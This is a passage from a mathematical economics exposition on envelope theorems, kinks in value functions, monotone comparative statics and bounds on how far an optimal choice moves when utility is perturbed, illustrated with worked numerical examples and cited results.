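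A chooser who controls θ at some cost will also avoid the kinks. Suppose the firm that produces whole units could spend money to raise its price. Stopping at 0.5 could be best only if the marginal cost of a higher price were both at least 1, the slope of V on the right, and at most 0, its slope on the left, which is impossible. The optimal θ is therefore a point where V has a derivative, even when V has many kinks elsewhere. Clausen and Strub's *A General and Intuitive Envelope Theorem* establishes first-order conditions for problems that mix continuous and discrete choices, including dynamic ones.

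These facts depend on a fixed feasible set. If the chooser maximises x subject to x ≤ θ and x ≤ 1, then V(θ) is the smaller of θ and 1. Its slope falls from 1 to 0 at θ = 1, which is a kink in the opposite direction, even though the objective is linear and the constraints are convex. Long, Mordukhovich and colleagues (2025), in *Qualitative and Generalized Differentiation Properties of Optimal Value Functions*, describe such kinks as an inherent feature of value functions, even with smooth objectives and convex constraints.

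### When a unique optimum is not enough

It is tempting to conclude that V has a derivative wherever the optimal choice is unique. Oyama and Takenawa (2018), in *On the (Non-)Differentiability of the Optimal Value Function*, gave counterexamples in which u is continuous and has a derivative in θ at every choice. A function with the same property is

u(x, θ) = 2θ²x/(x² + θ²) − x², with x between 0 and 1 and θ between −1 and 1,

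where u(0, 0) = 0.

At θ = 0 utility is −x², so the only optimal choice is x = 0 and V(0) = 0. At any other θ, the first term is at most |θ|, because 2|θ|x never exceeds x² + θ². So V is at most |θ|. The choice x = |θ| yields |θ| − θ², so V lies between |θ| − θ² and |θ|. Both bounds are 0 at θ = 0, with slope −1 on the left and 1 on the right, so V has the same kink.

The optimal choice is unique at every θ and moves continuously through zero. Setting the slope in x to zero gives exactly one solution for each θ other than zero, and it lies between 0 and |θ|. At θ = 0.1, the best choice is about 0.086 and V is about 0.091. But the choice x = 0 yields 0 at every θ, so ∂u/∂θ at the optimum for θ = 0 is 0, and the envelope formula would predict that V has slope 0 there. Keeping x = 0 when θ moves slightly away from 0 loses about |θ|, which is a first-order loss.

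The example violates only one of Danskin's conditions. The feasible set is compact and u is continuous, but for positive x

∂u/∂θ = 4θx³/(x² + θ²)²,

which equals 1 wherever x = θ, however close to zero, and 0 at the point where both are zero. The partial derivative is therefore discontinuous exactly where it matters. If ∂u/∂θ is jointly continuous, Oyama's slides show that it is enough for some optimal choice to vary continuously at θ. A compact feasible set, a continuous u and a unique optimum at θ together guarantee that it does.

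A kink can also appear at a unique optimum when the feasible set isn't compact. Suppose option 0 yields 0 and option n yields θ − 1/n for each positive integer n. At θ = 0, only option 0 is optimal. For positive θ, no option is best, because a higher n always yields more, with payoffs approaching θ. Let V be the least upper bound of the payoffs. Then V is 0 for negative θ and θ for positive θ, so it has a kink at θ = 0. Adding a limit option that yields exactly θ makes the set compact. This option ties with option 0 at θ = 0, and Danskin's theorem gives a left slope of 0 and a right slope of 1.

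In this example, the options that produce the kink are arbitrarily close to optimal at θ = 0, though none of them is optimal there. *Differentiability Properties of Optimal Value Functions* (2004) observes more generally that approximate solutions influence the value near a point more than other choices do. Yu gives a theorem that replaces compactness with a condition on the speed of convergence. The ratio of the change in u to the change in θ must approach ∂u/∂θ at a common rate for all choices, a property called equidifferentiability, and ∂u/∂θ at the starting θ must be bounded above. The right-hand slope of V is then the largest limit of ∂u/∂θ along any sequence of choices whose utility at θ approaches V(θ). In the example with infinitely many options, ∂u/∂θ = 1 for every option in the sequence 1, 2, 3, …, which gives the correct slope.

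The function with the unique, continuous optimum fails this test. At the starting point θ = 0, ∂u/∂θ is zero for every choice, but the ratio of changes at x = θ is 1 for every positive θ.

Katzourakis's result of September 2026 extends the use of near-optimal choices to problems about the essential supremum, where Danskin's formula makes no sense. The essential supremum is the highest level that remains after one discards any set of choices with size zero, such as a single point on a line. Danskin's formula can't be adapted by taking the essential supremum of ∂u/∂θ over the optimal choices, because X\*(θ) is often a single point, which the essential supremum ignores. Katzourakis instead takes the essential supremum of ∂u/∂θ over all choices with utility within ε of the best, and lets ε shrink to zero. For this he needs u and its derivative to be continuous in θ, uniformly across almost all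 choices.

For the firm with profit θx − x² at a price of θ = 1, the outputs within ε of maximum profit lie within √ε of 0.5. The largest ∂u/∂θ among them is 0.5 + √ε, which falls to 0.5, the slope of V, as ε goes to 0.

### The converse theorem

The textbook link between the envelope formula and the first-order condition relies on the slope of utility in x, which may not exist when the feasible set is arbitrary. Sinander restored the link with a first-order condition that makes sense for any set of options.

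Let c(θ) be any rule that assigns a choice to each parameter value, whether or not the choice is optimal, and let V_c(θ) = u(c(θ), θ) be the utility it yields. Think of each value of θ as a different person. Suppose that everyone between a and b copies the choice assigned to someone slightly further along, at a distance m. Their combined utility is

∫ u(c(s + m), s) ds, with s running from a to b.

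Sinander's outer first-order condition requires the derivative of this total with respect to m to be zero at m = 0, for every a and b inside the range. A small step of imitation then brings the group no first-order gain or loss. The derivative can exist even when the rule jumps, because it is the derivative of the total.

Suppose each u(x, θ) has a derivative in θ and these derivatives have a common bound. The theorem then states that a rule satisfies the envelope formula in its integral form exactly when it satisfies the outer first-order condition and V_c is absolutely continuous. The proof uses the fact that, when V_c is absolutely continuous, the derivative of the total equals V_c(b) − V_c(a) minus the integral of ∂u/∂θ along the rule. This is the total change in utility minus the direct effect, which leaves the indirect effect added up over the interval. The envelope formula holds exactly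 when this indirect effect is zero on every interval.

Firms facing different prices can each produce one unit at a cost of 0.5, or nothing. One rule switches to production at a price of 0.5, where a firm is indifferent. If every firm copies the choice assigned to a price higher by m, the firms with prices between 0.5 − m and 0.5 start producing too early and together lose m²/2. The derivative of this loss at m = 0 is zero, so the condition holds even though the choice jumps. Another rule switches only at 0.7. Under that rule, the firms just below 0.7 together gain 0.2m − m²/2 by copying, and the derivative at m = 0 is 0.2. The condition fails, and V_c jumps by 0.2 at the switch.

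Despite the converse, a rule can satisfy the formula without being optimal. In Sinander's example with u = xθ, the formula requires c(θ) × θ to equal the integral of c from 0 to θ, so the rule must equal its own average up to that point. Exactly the rules that are constant for all positive θ satisfy this, including the best rule, the worst rule, and a rule that always picks 0.3.

The same limitation matters to auction designers, who often choose payments to make the envelope formula hold. Suppose a designer wants to give a person who values an object at θ a probability θ of receiving it. With V(0) = 0, the formula requires an expected payment of θ²/2. Someone with value θ who reports t then gets an expected payoff of θt − t²/2, which is highest at t = θ, so reporting the true value is optimal.

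If the designer instead wants the chance to be 1 − θ, the formula requires paying the person θ²/2. A person with value θ who claims value t then gets θ(1 − t) + t²/2. The slope of this in t is zero at t = θ, as the first-order condition requires, but t = θ is a minimum. A person with value 0.5 gets 0.375 by being honest and 0.5 by claiming 0 or 1.

Sinander's application rules out this reversal by also requiring that people with higher θ be willing to pay more for a larger outcome and that the rule give them larger outcomes. Local optimality then implies full optimality. He shows that a designer can find suitable payments for any increasing rule, even when the outcomes are not numbers, as in the sale of information.

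## Why a smooth value does not guarantee a stable choice

For one common class of problems, the envelope formula identifies the choice as well as the slope of the value. Suppose utility is θx − c(x), where θ is a price and c is any cost function. The price-taking firm fits this form. The derivative of utility in θ, with the choice held fixed, is then x itself, so wherever V has a derivative,

V′(θ) = x\*(θ).

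This is Hotelling's lemma, applied to the price of the firm's output. An economist who knows a firm's maximum profit at every price can work out its output from the lemma without knowing its costs. Differentiating once more gives the sensitivity of the choice:

x\*′(θ) = V″(θ).

How fast the choice moves therefore depends on V″, the curvature of V, but the envelope theorem gives only V′. At a price of 1, firms with costs x² and 0.99x + 0.01x² have the same V′, but V″ is 0.5 for the first and 50 for the second. When the price rises to 1.001, maximum profit rises by nearly the same amount for both firms, 0.000500 for the first and 0.000525 for the second, but output rises by 0.0005 for the first and 0.05 for the second.

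Profit maximisation puts no upper limit on V″ either. The lecture notes *Production in the Differentiable Case* give the conditions under which profit and output figures, observed at every price, could come from some profit-maximising firm. If profit always equals the chosen quantities valued at the going prices, it is necessary and sufficient that Hotelling's lemma holds and that maximum profit is a convex function of prices, meaning that a straight line between two points of its graph never falls below the graph. A convex function can curve arbitrarily sharply. For example, if a firm's marginal cost rises only from 1 to 1.001 as its output goes from 0.5 to 100, a price rise from 1 to 1.001 raises its best output from 0.5 to 100.

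A bounded feasible set limits how far the optimal choice can move in total. If the firm can't produce more than 100 units, V′ always lies between 0 and 100, so V″ can't add up to more than 100 over all prices. Output can therefore respond at a rate of 50 or more units per unit of price only over price ranges with a total length of at most 2. Output may still be very sensitive to price within a narrow band, and the slope of V at a single price does not show whether that price is in such a band.

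When the parameter does not enter as a price, V can be smooth while the best choice moves fast or jumps. With u = −(x − 100θ)², V is zero at every θ, but the best choice moves by 100 for each unit of θ. With u = θ³x and x between −1 and 1, V is |θ|³, which has a continuous second derivative, but the best choice jumps from −1 to 1 as θ rises through zero.

### A direction without a size

The price form does determine the direction of the move. Let x be optimal at θ and x′ optimal at θ′. Since x remains feasible when the price changes,

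V(θ′) ≥ θ′x − c(x) = V(θ) + x(θ′ − θ).

The right-hand side is one of the straight lines whose upper envelope is V. A function that has such a line touching it from below at every point is convex. The same inequality with the two prices swapped is V(θ) ≥ V(θ′) + x′(θ − θ′). Adding the two inequalities cancels the values and leaves

(θ′ − θ)(x′ − x) ≥ 0.

If the price rises, output cannot fall. *Cost Minimization (among other things)*, a lecture from the same course, calls this the Law of Supply and gives it for any number of goods. In that version, the sum over all goods of price change times output change cannot be negative. The derivation does not assume that costs are smooth or have any particular shape. With two goods, the output of one may fall even though its own price has risen, as long as the sum is not negative. For example, if prices rise by 0.1 and 0.2 while outputs change by −1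 and 0.6, the sum is −0.1 + 0.12 = 0.02.

The inequality holds equally for a firm that raises output by 0.05 and for one that raises it by 50.

Topkis's theorem extends the result about direction to problems without prices. Suppose the choice is a single number from a fixed feasible set, and that utility has increasing differences, meaning that the gain from moving from any lower choice to any higher one never shrinks as θ rises. Then neither the largest nor the smallest optimal choice ever falls as θ rises. To prove this for the largest, let x be the largest optimal choice at θ, and suppose some lower choice x′ is optimal at a higher value θ′. At θ, x is at least as good as x′. Its advantage over x′ cannot shrink, so x is also at least as good as x′ at θ′ and must be optimal there, which means x′ is not the largest optimal choice at θ′.

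For a driver choosing a speed, more potholes reduce the gain from going faster, so they cannot raise the best speed. The theorem holds whether the driver slows by one mile an hour or by forty.

Economists call this approach monotone comparative statics. The lecture on cost minimisation describes it as "predicting the sign of a change, but not necessarily its magnitude". It came out of work by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, who noticed in the late 1980s that many American manufacturers were abandoning the traditional specialised production line. These manufacturers bought programmable equipment, cut inventories, made smaller batches and widened their product lines, and most firms adopted either nearly all of these changes or nearly none. Milgrom and Roberts argued that falling costs of computing and flexible machinery had triggered the shift, and that each change made the others more worthwhile.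 They needed mathematics that allowed for jumps, so they used tools that do not rely on derivatives.

*Monotone Comparative Statics* (Milgrom and Shannon, 1994) then gave a necessary and sufficient condition for the optimal set to move in one direction with the parameter. For a single choice variable, the condition is single crossing, which means that if a higher choice beats a lower one at some θ, it also beats it at every higher θ. When x is a list, utility must also be quasisupermodular, which roughly means that if raising some entries is worthwhile, it stays worthwhile when the other entries are higher. *A Comment on: "Monotone Comparative Statics"* (Amir and Rietzke, 2025) showed that much weaker conditions suffice when one compares only two problems, such as a monopolist's and a social planner's, and that the two objectives then need not be quasisupermodular. This widens the range of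 problems in which the direction of the change is certain, but it does not determine the size of the change.

### Small changes that move the choice far

In the earlier example, u = θx with x between −1 and 1, and V = |θ| has a kink at zero. If θ rises from −0.001 to 0.001, the best choice goes from −1 to 1, the full width of the feasible set, while V is 0.001 both before and after. Someone who kept the old choice of −1 would lose only 0.002.

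The jump can matter much more to other people than to the person choosing. Salas (2024), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, considers a leader who sets a parameter θ and a follower who then makes the best choice for themselves. Written as a maximisation, the follower picks x between 0 and 1 to maximise θx, and the leader wants to minimise a loss of |θ| + x. If the leader sets θ = −0.001, the follower picks 0 and the leader's loss is 0.001. If the leader sets θ = 0.001, the follower picks 1 and the loss is 1.001, although the follower's own utility differs by only 0.001 between the two cases. At θ = 0 the follower is indifferent, so the loss could be anything from 0 to 1. A leader who counts on the follower to break ties favourably does best by setting θ = 0. A leader who expects the worst has no best choice, because the loss approaches 0 as θ rises towards 0 but jumps to 1 at θ =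 0.

In these examples, the chooser is indifferent among all the options at the moment of the jump. A unique best choice can also be very sensitive to small changes in utility. Let u = θx − x⁴. For positive θ, the slope θ − 4x³ is zero at x = (θ/4)^(1/3), which is the only maximum because u is strictly concave. Raising θ from 0 to 0.004 moves the best choice from 0 to 0.1, while the best attainable utility rises from 0 to 0.0004 − 0.0001 = 0.0003.

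The choice has moved 25 times as far as the parameter, and the ratio grows as the change shrinks. With θ = 0.000004, the choice moves to 0.01, which is 2,500 times the change in θ. The choice never jumps, and V has a derivative everywhere. But V″ becomes infinite at θ = 0, so no Lipschitz constant limits how fast the choice moves near there. This happens because −x⁴ is almost flat around its peak. *On the growth of nonconvex functionals at strict local minimizers* (Domínguez Corella and Lê, 2024) shows that the move can't be bounded by a constant times a power of the change without a condition on how fast utility falls away from its peak.

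Even if utility curves sharply at its peak, a small change in utility can move the best choice far away when another peak is nearly as high. Let x lie between 0 and 10, and let utility be the larger of 1 − x² and 0.99 − (x − 10)². Utility peaks at 1 when x = 0 and at 0.99 when x = 10. Adding 0.002x changes utility by at most 0.02. The first peak moves to x = 0.001 and barely rises, while utility at x = 10 rises to 1.01. The best choice therefore moves from 0 to 10, although the best attainable utility rises by only 0.01.

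Near each peak, utility curves as strongly as the profit of the firm with μ = 2. The same tilt would move that firm's best choice by κ/μ = 0.001, which is exactly how far the peak near 0 moved. But the κ/μ formula requires strong concavity everywhere, and utility is not strongly concave in the valley between the peaks. Whether the choice switches peaks depends on the 0.01 gap in height between them. If utility changes by less than 0.005 at every point, the peak near 0 stays higher.

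Ordinary cost curves can give profit two peaks as output varies. When marginal cost first falls and then rises with output, the cost minimisation lecture shows that a firm should produce nothing at prices below its minimum average cost. Above that price, it should produce at the higher of the two outputs where price equals marginal cost. Suppose x units cost x³ − 4x² + 8x. Average cost is then x² − 4x + 8, which reaches its minimum of 4 at an output of 2. At a price of 3.99 the firm's best output is 0, and at 4.01 it is slightly more than 2. The price has risen by half a per cent, and at the higher price the firm would give up a profit of only about 0.02 by staying idle.

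*Stability Analysis of an Integrated Multistage Stochastic Programming and Markov Decision Process* (2025) gives a similar example, which minimises a concave cost over choices between 0 and 2. A small perturbation changes the set of optimal choices drastically because the original set consists of separate pieces.

Jumps are unavoidable when x must be a whole number, as for the firm that produces whole units, but concavity keeps them small. Sah and Zhao (1990), in *Some envelope theorems for integer and discrete choice variables*, prove that V stays continuous and that, if utility is strictly concave, at most two whole numbers can tie, and these must be neighbours. Each further unit adds less utility than the one before, so at most one unit can add exactly zero. The choice therefore never jumps by more than one unit at a single parameter value. One unit may still be a large change when x counts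 factories or children, which are among the choices Sah and Zhao have in mind.

### What Berge's theorem guarantees

Claude Berge's maximum theorem of 1959 is the general result on what remains stable. If the feasible set is compact and u is jointly continuous in x and θ, then V is continuous and at least one optimal choice exists at each θ. It also follows that if parameter values θ₁, θ₂, … approach θ, and x₁, x₂, … are optimal choices at those values, then some subsequence of x₁, x₂, … converges to a choice in X\*(θ).

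When the feasible set is fixed, the proof starts like that of Danskin's theorem. By compactness, some subsequence of the choices xₙ converges to a feasible x̄. Each xₙ is optimal at θₙ, so u(xₙ, θₙ) ≥ u(y, θₙ) for every feasible y. Since u is continuous, taking the limit along the subsequence gives u(x̄, θ) ≥ u(y, θ), so x̄ is optimal at θ. The same limit shows that the values V(θₙ) approach V(θ).

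Wilkins (2024), in *Correspondences and Hemicontinuity*, proves the theorem for feasible sets that move continuously with the parameter. He also gives an example of a set that moves discontinuously, containing the numbers from 1 to 2 when θ is negative and those from 0 to 3 otherwise. For someone who wants the largest x, V jumps from 2 to 3 at θ = 0. Compactness also matters. The earlier function 2θx/(θ² + x²), with 0 < x ≤ 1, has a feasible set that lacks the endpoint 0, and its value jumps from 0 to 1.

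Berge's theorem allows the set of optimal choices to grow suddenly at a particular θ, as another of Wilkins's examples shows. Two choices x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and utility is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, with θ₂ positive. If θ₁ is positive, the best choice is (1, 1), and if θ₁ is negative, it is (−1, 1). At θ₁ = 0, the whole edge between these corners is optimal, including the corners themselves, as the theorem requires. But a point between the corners, such as (0.3, 1), is optimal only when θ₁ is exactly zero, and no optimal choice at a nearby nonzero θ₁ is close to it. Two people with almost the same θ can therefore make choices at opposite ends of the edge.

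If only one choice is optimal at θ, optimal choices at values approaching θ must converge to it, so the choice is continuous at θ. But continuity alone doesn't limit how fast the choice moves. In the quartic example, the best choice is unique and continuous, yet a change of 0.000004 moves it 2,500 times as far. Continuity also doesn't determine how large a change must be to make the choice jump. When the two peaks have heights 1 and 0.99, the best choice is unique and barely moves under small tilts, but it switches peaks at a tilt of about 0.001x. If the second peak had height 0.999999, the switch would come at about 0.0000001x, and Berge's theorem would apply just as well.

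The theorem also extends to utility functions that are only approximations. Motivated by forecasting errors, measurement errors and rounding, Cotrina, Fierro and López (2026), in *Sequential Stability of the Value Function and the Solution Mapping*, study sequences of utility functions that approach a true one, along with sequences of feasible sets. The result depends on how the approximations converge. Suppose the true utility is x, for x between 0 and 1, so that the best choice is 1. Let the kth approximation add a narrow spike of height 2 centred at 1/k, which falls to zero at 0 and at 2/k. At any fixed x, the spike is zero once k is large enough, so the approximations converge to the true utility at every point. Yet the best choice under the kth approximation is 1/k, which approaches 0 instead of 1, and the best attainable utility approaches 2 instead of 1.

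Cotrina and colleagues use a stricter condition, continuous convergence, which requires the approximations to converge along every convergent sequence of choices and parameters. The spike violates it because utility at x = 1/k approaches 2, while true utility at the limit point is 0. On a compact set with a continuous true utility, continuous convergence holds whenever the maximum distance δ shrinks to zero, but the spike keeps δ at 2. Cotrina and colleagues also use hypo-convergence, which allows narrow dips but not narrow spikes. A narrow dip does little harm to a maximiser because almost equally good options remain beside it, whereas a spike creates a new best option.

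### What counts as a slight change

For each of the seemingly small changes above, the table gives the maximum distance δ and the gradient distance κ between the old and new utility functions, and how far the best choice moved as a result. The last row is the example with peaks at 0 and 10.

| Utility before | Feasible x | Added term | δ | κ | Move in best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −x² | −1 to 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
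| −x² | −1 to 1 | 0.1x | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| −x² | −1 to 1 | 0.001 sin(1000x) | 0.001 | 1 | 0.0016 |
| −x⁴ | −1 to 1 | 0.004x | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.1 |
| −0.001x | −1 to 1 | 0.002x | 0.002 | 0.002 | 2 |
| Two peaks | 0 to 10 | 0.002x | 0.02 | 0.002 | 10 |

Neither distance, δ or κ, predicts by itself how far the optimal choice moves. The choice does not move at all for the largest δ in the table or for the smallest κ. When κ is 0.002, the choice moves by 2 in one row and by 10 in another, and on the parabola −x² it would move by only 0.001.

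The ripple 0.001 sin(1000x) shows the difference between the two distances most clearly. Its δ is only 0.001, so a choice that was much worse than the best one stays worse, and the best choice moves only to the crest of the nearest wave. But the slope of the new utility, −2x + cos(1000x), is zero at points throughout the range from −0.5 to 0.5, and roughly 160 of these points are local peaks. A person who compares all the options would hardly notice the ripple. A person who only tries small steps away from their current choice could get stuck at any of these peaks, as far as 0.5 from the best choice.

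Conversely, if the feasible choices form an interval of width D and the slopes never differ by more than κ, the difference in levels can't vary by more than κD across the interval. A small κ therefore implies a small δ when the interval is short, apart from a constant that affects no choice. Over a long interval, small differences in slope can add up. A slope of 0.002 changes the relative height of two peaks 10 apart by 0.02, which is enough to overturn a gap of 0.01 between them.

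Both distances also depend on the units of utility. A firm that counts profit in cents instead of dollars multiplies δ, κ and μ by 100 and makes the same choices. With profit θx − x² in dollars, a price rise of 0.1 gives κ = 0.1 and μ = 2. In cents, κ is 10 and μ is 200. Output moves by 0.05 in both cases, which equals κ/μ. Only ratios of this kind can be informative about the choice. The units of x also support using these ratios, since measuring output in dozens divides output, κ/μ and the square root of δ/μ by 12.

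So a change in utility can be slight only relative to the scale of the utility function. For x between 0 and 1, −0.000001x² and −0.000001(x − 1)² differ by at most 0.000001 in level and 0.000002 in slope, but their best choices are at opposite ends of the feasible set. Conversely, on the interval from −1 to 1, −x² and −2x² are far apart by both measures (δ = 1 and κ = 2) but rank all the options identically. Comparing the preferences behind two utility functions therefore requires putting the functions on a common scale first.

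Any strictly increasing transformation of a utility function, not just multiplication by a positive constant, preserves the ranking of riskless options and therefore the best choice, but it can change the curvature completely. For example, −x⁴ and −x² rank every pair of options the same way, since both are higher the closer x is to zero, but only −x² is strongly concave. Adding 0.004x moves the best choice from 0 to 0.1 under −x⁴ but only to 0.002 under −x², a fiftyfold difference.

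Results about the direction in which the optimal choice moves are less exposed to this problem. Single crossing depends only on which of two options is better, so it still holds after any increasing transformation of utility, although increasing differences may not.

A ranking of options does not by itself give utility a scale. For a firm, money provides one. For a person who maximises expected utility, choices between risky options determine the scale, up to multiplication by a positive constant and addition of any constant. For example, two people rank sure amounts of money identically if one's utility is the amount and the other's is its square root. Offered a sure payment of 49 or a coin flip for 100 or nothing, the first takes the coin flip, which is worth 50 on average. The second takes the sure payment, because √49 = 7 exceeds the coin flip's expected utility of 5. If riskless choices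 are the only evidence about a person's preferences, the scale is arbitrary, and whether a change in their utility function is small depends on which of the equivalent functions one starts from.

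## Bounds on the move when utility is strongly concave

Strong concavity sets a minimum curvature for utility, so the size of a change in utility limits how far the best choice can move. This limit is much tighter if we know how much the slopes of utility have changed than if we know only how much its levels have.

Let u be the old utility and w the new one, both defined on the same convex feasible set, and suppose u is strongly concave with constant μ. Let x be the best choice under u, x′ a best choice under w, and d the distance between them. For two lists of numbers a and b, a·b is the sum of the products of their entries, which never exceeds the Euclidean length of a times that of b.

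### When the change in slopes is known

Strong concavity first has to become a statement about slopes. By definition, the function h = u + (μ/2)|x|² is concave, so its graph lies on or below each of its tangents. Using the tangent at x and then the tangent at x′,

h(x′) ≤ h(x) + ∇h(x)·(x′ − x),

h(x) ≤ h(x′) + ∇h(x′)·(x − x′),

where ∇ denotes the gradient. Adding the two lines cancels the levels and leaves [∇h(x) − ∇h(x′)]·(x′ − x) ≥ 0. Since ∇h(x) = ∇u(x) + μx, this becomes

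[∇u(x) − ∇u(x′)]·(x′ − x) ≥ μd².

For a single choice variable, the inequality means that the slope of u falls by at least μd over a distance d. Zhou (2018), in *On the Fenchel Duality between Strong Convexity and Lipschitz Continuous Gradient*, shows that the corresponding inequality for minimisation is equivalent to strong convexity.

The rest of the proof uses the fact that x and x′ are optimal. Because the feasible set is convex, a small step from x towards x′ is feasible. It cannot raise u, so ∇u(x)·(x′ − x) ≤ 0. Dropping this term from the inequality above gives

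−∇u(x′)·(x′ − x) ≥ μd².

A small step from x′ back towards x cannot raise w either, so ∇w(x′)·(x′ − x) ≥ 0. Adding this to the left-hand side gives

[∇w(x′) − ∇u(x′)]·(x′ − x) ≥ μd².

The bracket is the difference between the two slopes at x′, and its length is at most the gradient distance κ. The left-hand side is therefore at most κd, and dividing by μd gives the slope bound:

d ≤ κ/μ.

With μ = 2 and κ = 0.1, the best choice moves by at most 0.05.

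The proof does not use the curvature of w, so the new utility need not be concave. The lemma in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2009), a paper on fitting models without revealing individuals' data, assumes that both functions are strongly convex, but its proof uses the strong convexity of only one.

The proof also assumes very little about x′, only that no small step from x′ towards x raises w to first order. This is true of every local peak of w, so all of these peaks lie within κ/μ of the old optimum. For example, adding the ripple 0.001 sin(1000x) to −x² creates many local peaks, and they all lie within 0.5 of zero because κ = 1 and μ = 2.

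Convexity of the feasible set matters because it makes the small steps possible. The firm that can produce only whole units at a cost of x²/2 has strongly concave profit with μ = 1. A price rise from 1.499 to 1.501 gives κ = 0.002, yet the best output goes from 1 to 2. At the lower price the firm would gain from producing slightly more than one unit, but it can produce only whole units.

The slope bound is tight, since the price-taking firm with profit θx − x² attains it. Attouch and Wets (1988), in *Quantitative Stability of Variational Systems*, prove the bound for tilts even when the choice has infinitely many components, and note that equality can occur. With several choice variables, equality requires the tilt to point in the direction in which utility curves least. For example, u = −x₁² − 25x₂² has curvature 2 in x₁ and 50 in x₂, so μ = 2. Adding 0.1x₁ moves the best choice by 0.05,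 the most the bound allows, while adding 0.1x₂ moves it by only 0.002.

Spokoiny (2025), in *Sharp bounds in perturbed smooth optimization*, estimates the move instead of bounding the worst case. For a quadratic utility, the move is exactly the inverse of the curvature matrix times the tilt, so each component of the tilt is divided by the curvature in that direction. For other smooth functions, he uses the curvature at the old optimum and bounds the error explicitly. For example, the utility −x² − |x|³/3 has curvature 2 at zero and higher curvature away from it. A tilt of 0.1x gives an estimate of 0.05, while the true move is 0.0488. With a tilt of 0.01x, the estimate is 0.005 and the true move is 0.004988. Making the tilt ten times smaller therefore makes the error about a hundred times smaller.

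Spokoiny also observes that any point is the exact optimum of a suitably tilted problem. Suppose the firm produces 0.47 at a price of 1. The slope of its profit there is 1 − 0.94 = 0.06, so 0.47 would be the best output at a price of 0.94. By the slope bound, the best output at the actual price is then within 0.06/2 = 0.03 of 0.47. An adviser who knows that profit is strongly concave can work this out from the slope at the current output, without finding the optimum.

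### When a parameter moves the slopes

Often the old and new utilities are u(x, θ) and u(x, θ′), members of one family. Suppose the slope of utility in x is β-Lipschitz in the parameter, meaning that at any fixed choice it changes by at most β times the change in θ. Then κ is at most β|θ′ − θ|, and the slope bound becomes

d ≤ (β/μ)|θ′ − θ|.

The optimal choice is therefore a Lipschitz function of the parameter, with constant β/μ. For the price-taking firm, β is 1 because one more unit of price raises the slope of profit by one. For u = −(x − 100θ)², the slope in x is −2x + 200θ, so β = 200 and μ = 2. The bound is 100 per unit of θ, which is exactly how fast the optimal choice x = 100θ moves.

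At a single point, the implicit function formula for x\*′(θ) implies the same bound, because its numerator is at most β in absolute value and its denominator is at least μ. The Lipschitz version covers changes of any size and holds even when the best choice is at the edge of the feasible set, where the formula can fail. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) uses the Lipschitz version for a model trained against an adversary. In that setting, θ is the model's parameters and x is the altered data the adversary picks, so the bound limits how quickly the worst-case data can change as training updates θ.

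### When only the change in levels is known

Suppose now that u and w differ by at most δ at every feasible choice, with no information about their slopes. The proof starts from how far utility falls away from its peak. For any fraction t between 0 and 1, strong concavity puts the graph of u above the straight line joining two of its points by a definite amount:

u((1 − t)x + tx′) ≥ (1 − t)u(x) + t u(x′) + (μ/2)t(1 − t)d².

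The left-hand side is at most u(x), because x is optimal. Subtracting (1 − t)u(x) from both sides and dividing by t gives u(x) ≥ u(x′) + (μ/2)(1 − t)d². Letting t shrink to zero,

u(x) − u(x′) ≥ (μ/2)d².

*Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* (2015) proves the version for minimisation in the same way. No derivative appears, so u may have kinks.

The next step splits the same gap into three parts:

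u(x) − u(x′) = [u(x) − w(x)] + [w(x) − w(x′)] + [w(x′) − u(x′)].

The first and last brackets are at most δ each. The middle one is at most zero, because x′ is best under w. Hence (μ/2)d² ≤ 2δ, which gives the level bound:

d ≤ 2√(δ/μ).

With μ = 2 and δ = 0.01, the best choice moves by at most about 0.14. This bound holds even if the new utility is discontinuous, as long as it has a best choice.

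Adding a constant to utility changes no choice, so one should remove any constant from w − u before measuring δ. The smallest usable δ is then half the gap between the largest and smallest values of w − u.

To move the best choice nearly as far as the level bound allows, a change has to lower utility around the old peak and raise it somewhere else. For example, a change to −x² can lower utility by 0.01 between −0.1 and 0.1, with the reduction shrinking to zero by −0.12 and 0.12, and add a narrow spike of height 0.01 at x = 0.14. Away from the spike, utility is then at most −0.01, because it has been lowered by 0.01 between −0.1 and 0.1, and x² is at least 0.01 everywhere else. At the top of the spike it is −0.0196 + 0.01 = −0.0096, so the best choice moves from 0 to 0.14. The same construction works at any distance below the level bound of √0.02, or about 0.1414. Lowering utility only in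 a narrow dip at zero would not work, because choices just outside the dip would still beat the spike.

Phu and Pho (2010), in *Global infimum of strictly convex quadratic functions with bounded perturbations*, prove the level bound for quadratic functions on convex sets and show that it is sharp. They also prove that the global optima of the perturbed function lie no further apart than twice the level bound, and that any choice that is best among all feasible choices within that distance of it is best overall. For μ = 2 and δ = 0.01 the distance is about 0.28, so a search that checks every feasible choice within 0.28 of its current position at each step cannot get stuck at a local peak.

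A level bound can also hold under some changes in the feasible set. *Private estimation algorithms for stochastic block models and mixture models* (2023) treats two problems whose feasible sets differ but overlap. It requires that each option in one set have a counterpart, feasible in both problems, with nearly the same value. If the values agree to within δ, the optima are at most √(12δ/μ) apart. With the same numbers, the bound on the move rises from 0.14 to 0.24.

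### Why levels give only a square root

At a distance d from its peak, a parabola with curvature μ has a slope of size μd and has fallen by (μ/2)d². A change in utility can create a new peak there only if it cancels the slope, which takes a change in slope proportional to d. If we know only how much the level of utility can change, we must allow for a change that cancels the fall in height, which is proportional to d². Very small changes in level can therefore reorder the choices near the peak, where the parabola is nearly flat. With μ = 2, guaranteeing a move of at most 0.1 requires limiting the change in slope to κ ≤ 0.2 or the change in level to δ ≤ 0.005. For a move of at most 0.01, the limits are κ ≤ 0.02 or δ ≤ 0.00005.

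One might suspect that the square root comes from trenches and spikes, and would disappear if the new utility were concave too. An example of Attouch and Wets, rescaled so that μ = 2, rules this out. Let

u = −x² − 2a|x| and w = −x² − 2a|x − a|, with a positive.

Both functions are strongly concave. The first peaks at 0. The second, w, peaks at a because its slope is positive to the left of a, where it equals 2(a − x), and negative to the right. Their levels differ by at most δ = 2a². With a = 0.1, the best choice moves by 0.1 while δ is 0.02. With a = 0.01, it moves by 0.01 while δ is 0.0002. The move is always √(δ/2), half of what the level bound allows.

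The square root remains even when the perturbed utility is smooth. Adding 0.01 sin(10x) to −x² keeps the second derivative between −3 and −1, so the sum is smooth and strongly concave, and the best choice moves from 0 to 0.045. Adding 0.0001 sin(100x), which is a hundred times smaller, moves the best choice to 0.0045, a tenth as far.

The table applies both bounds to changes in −x² with x between −1 and 1.

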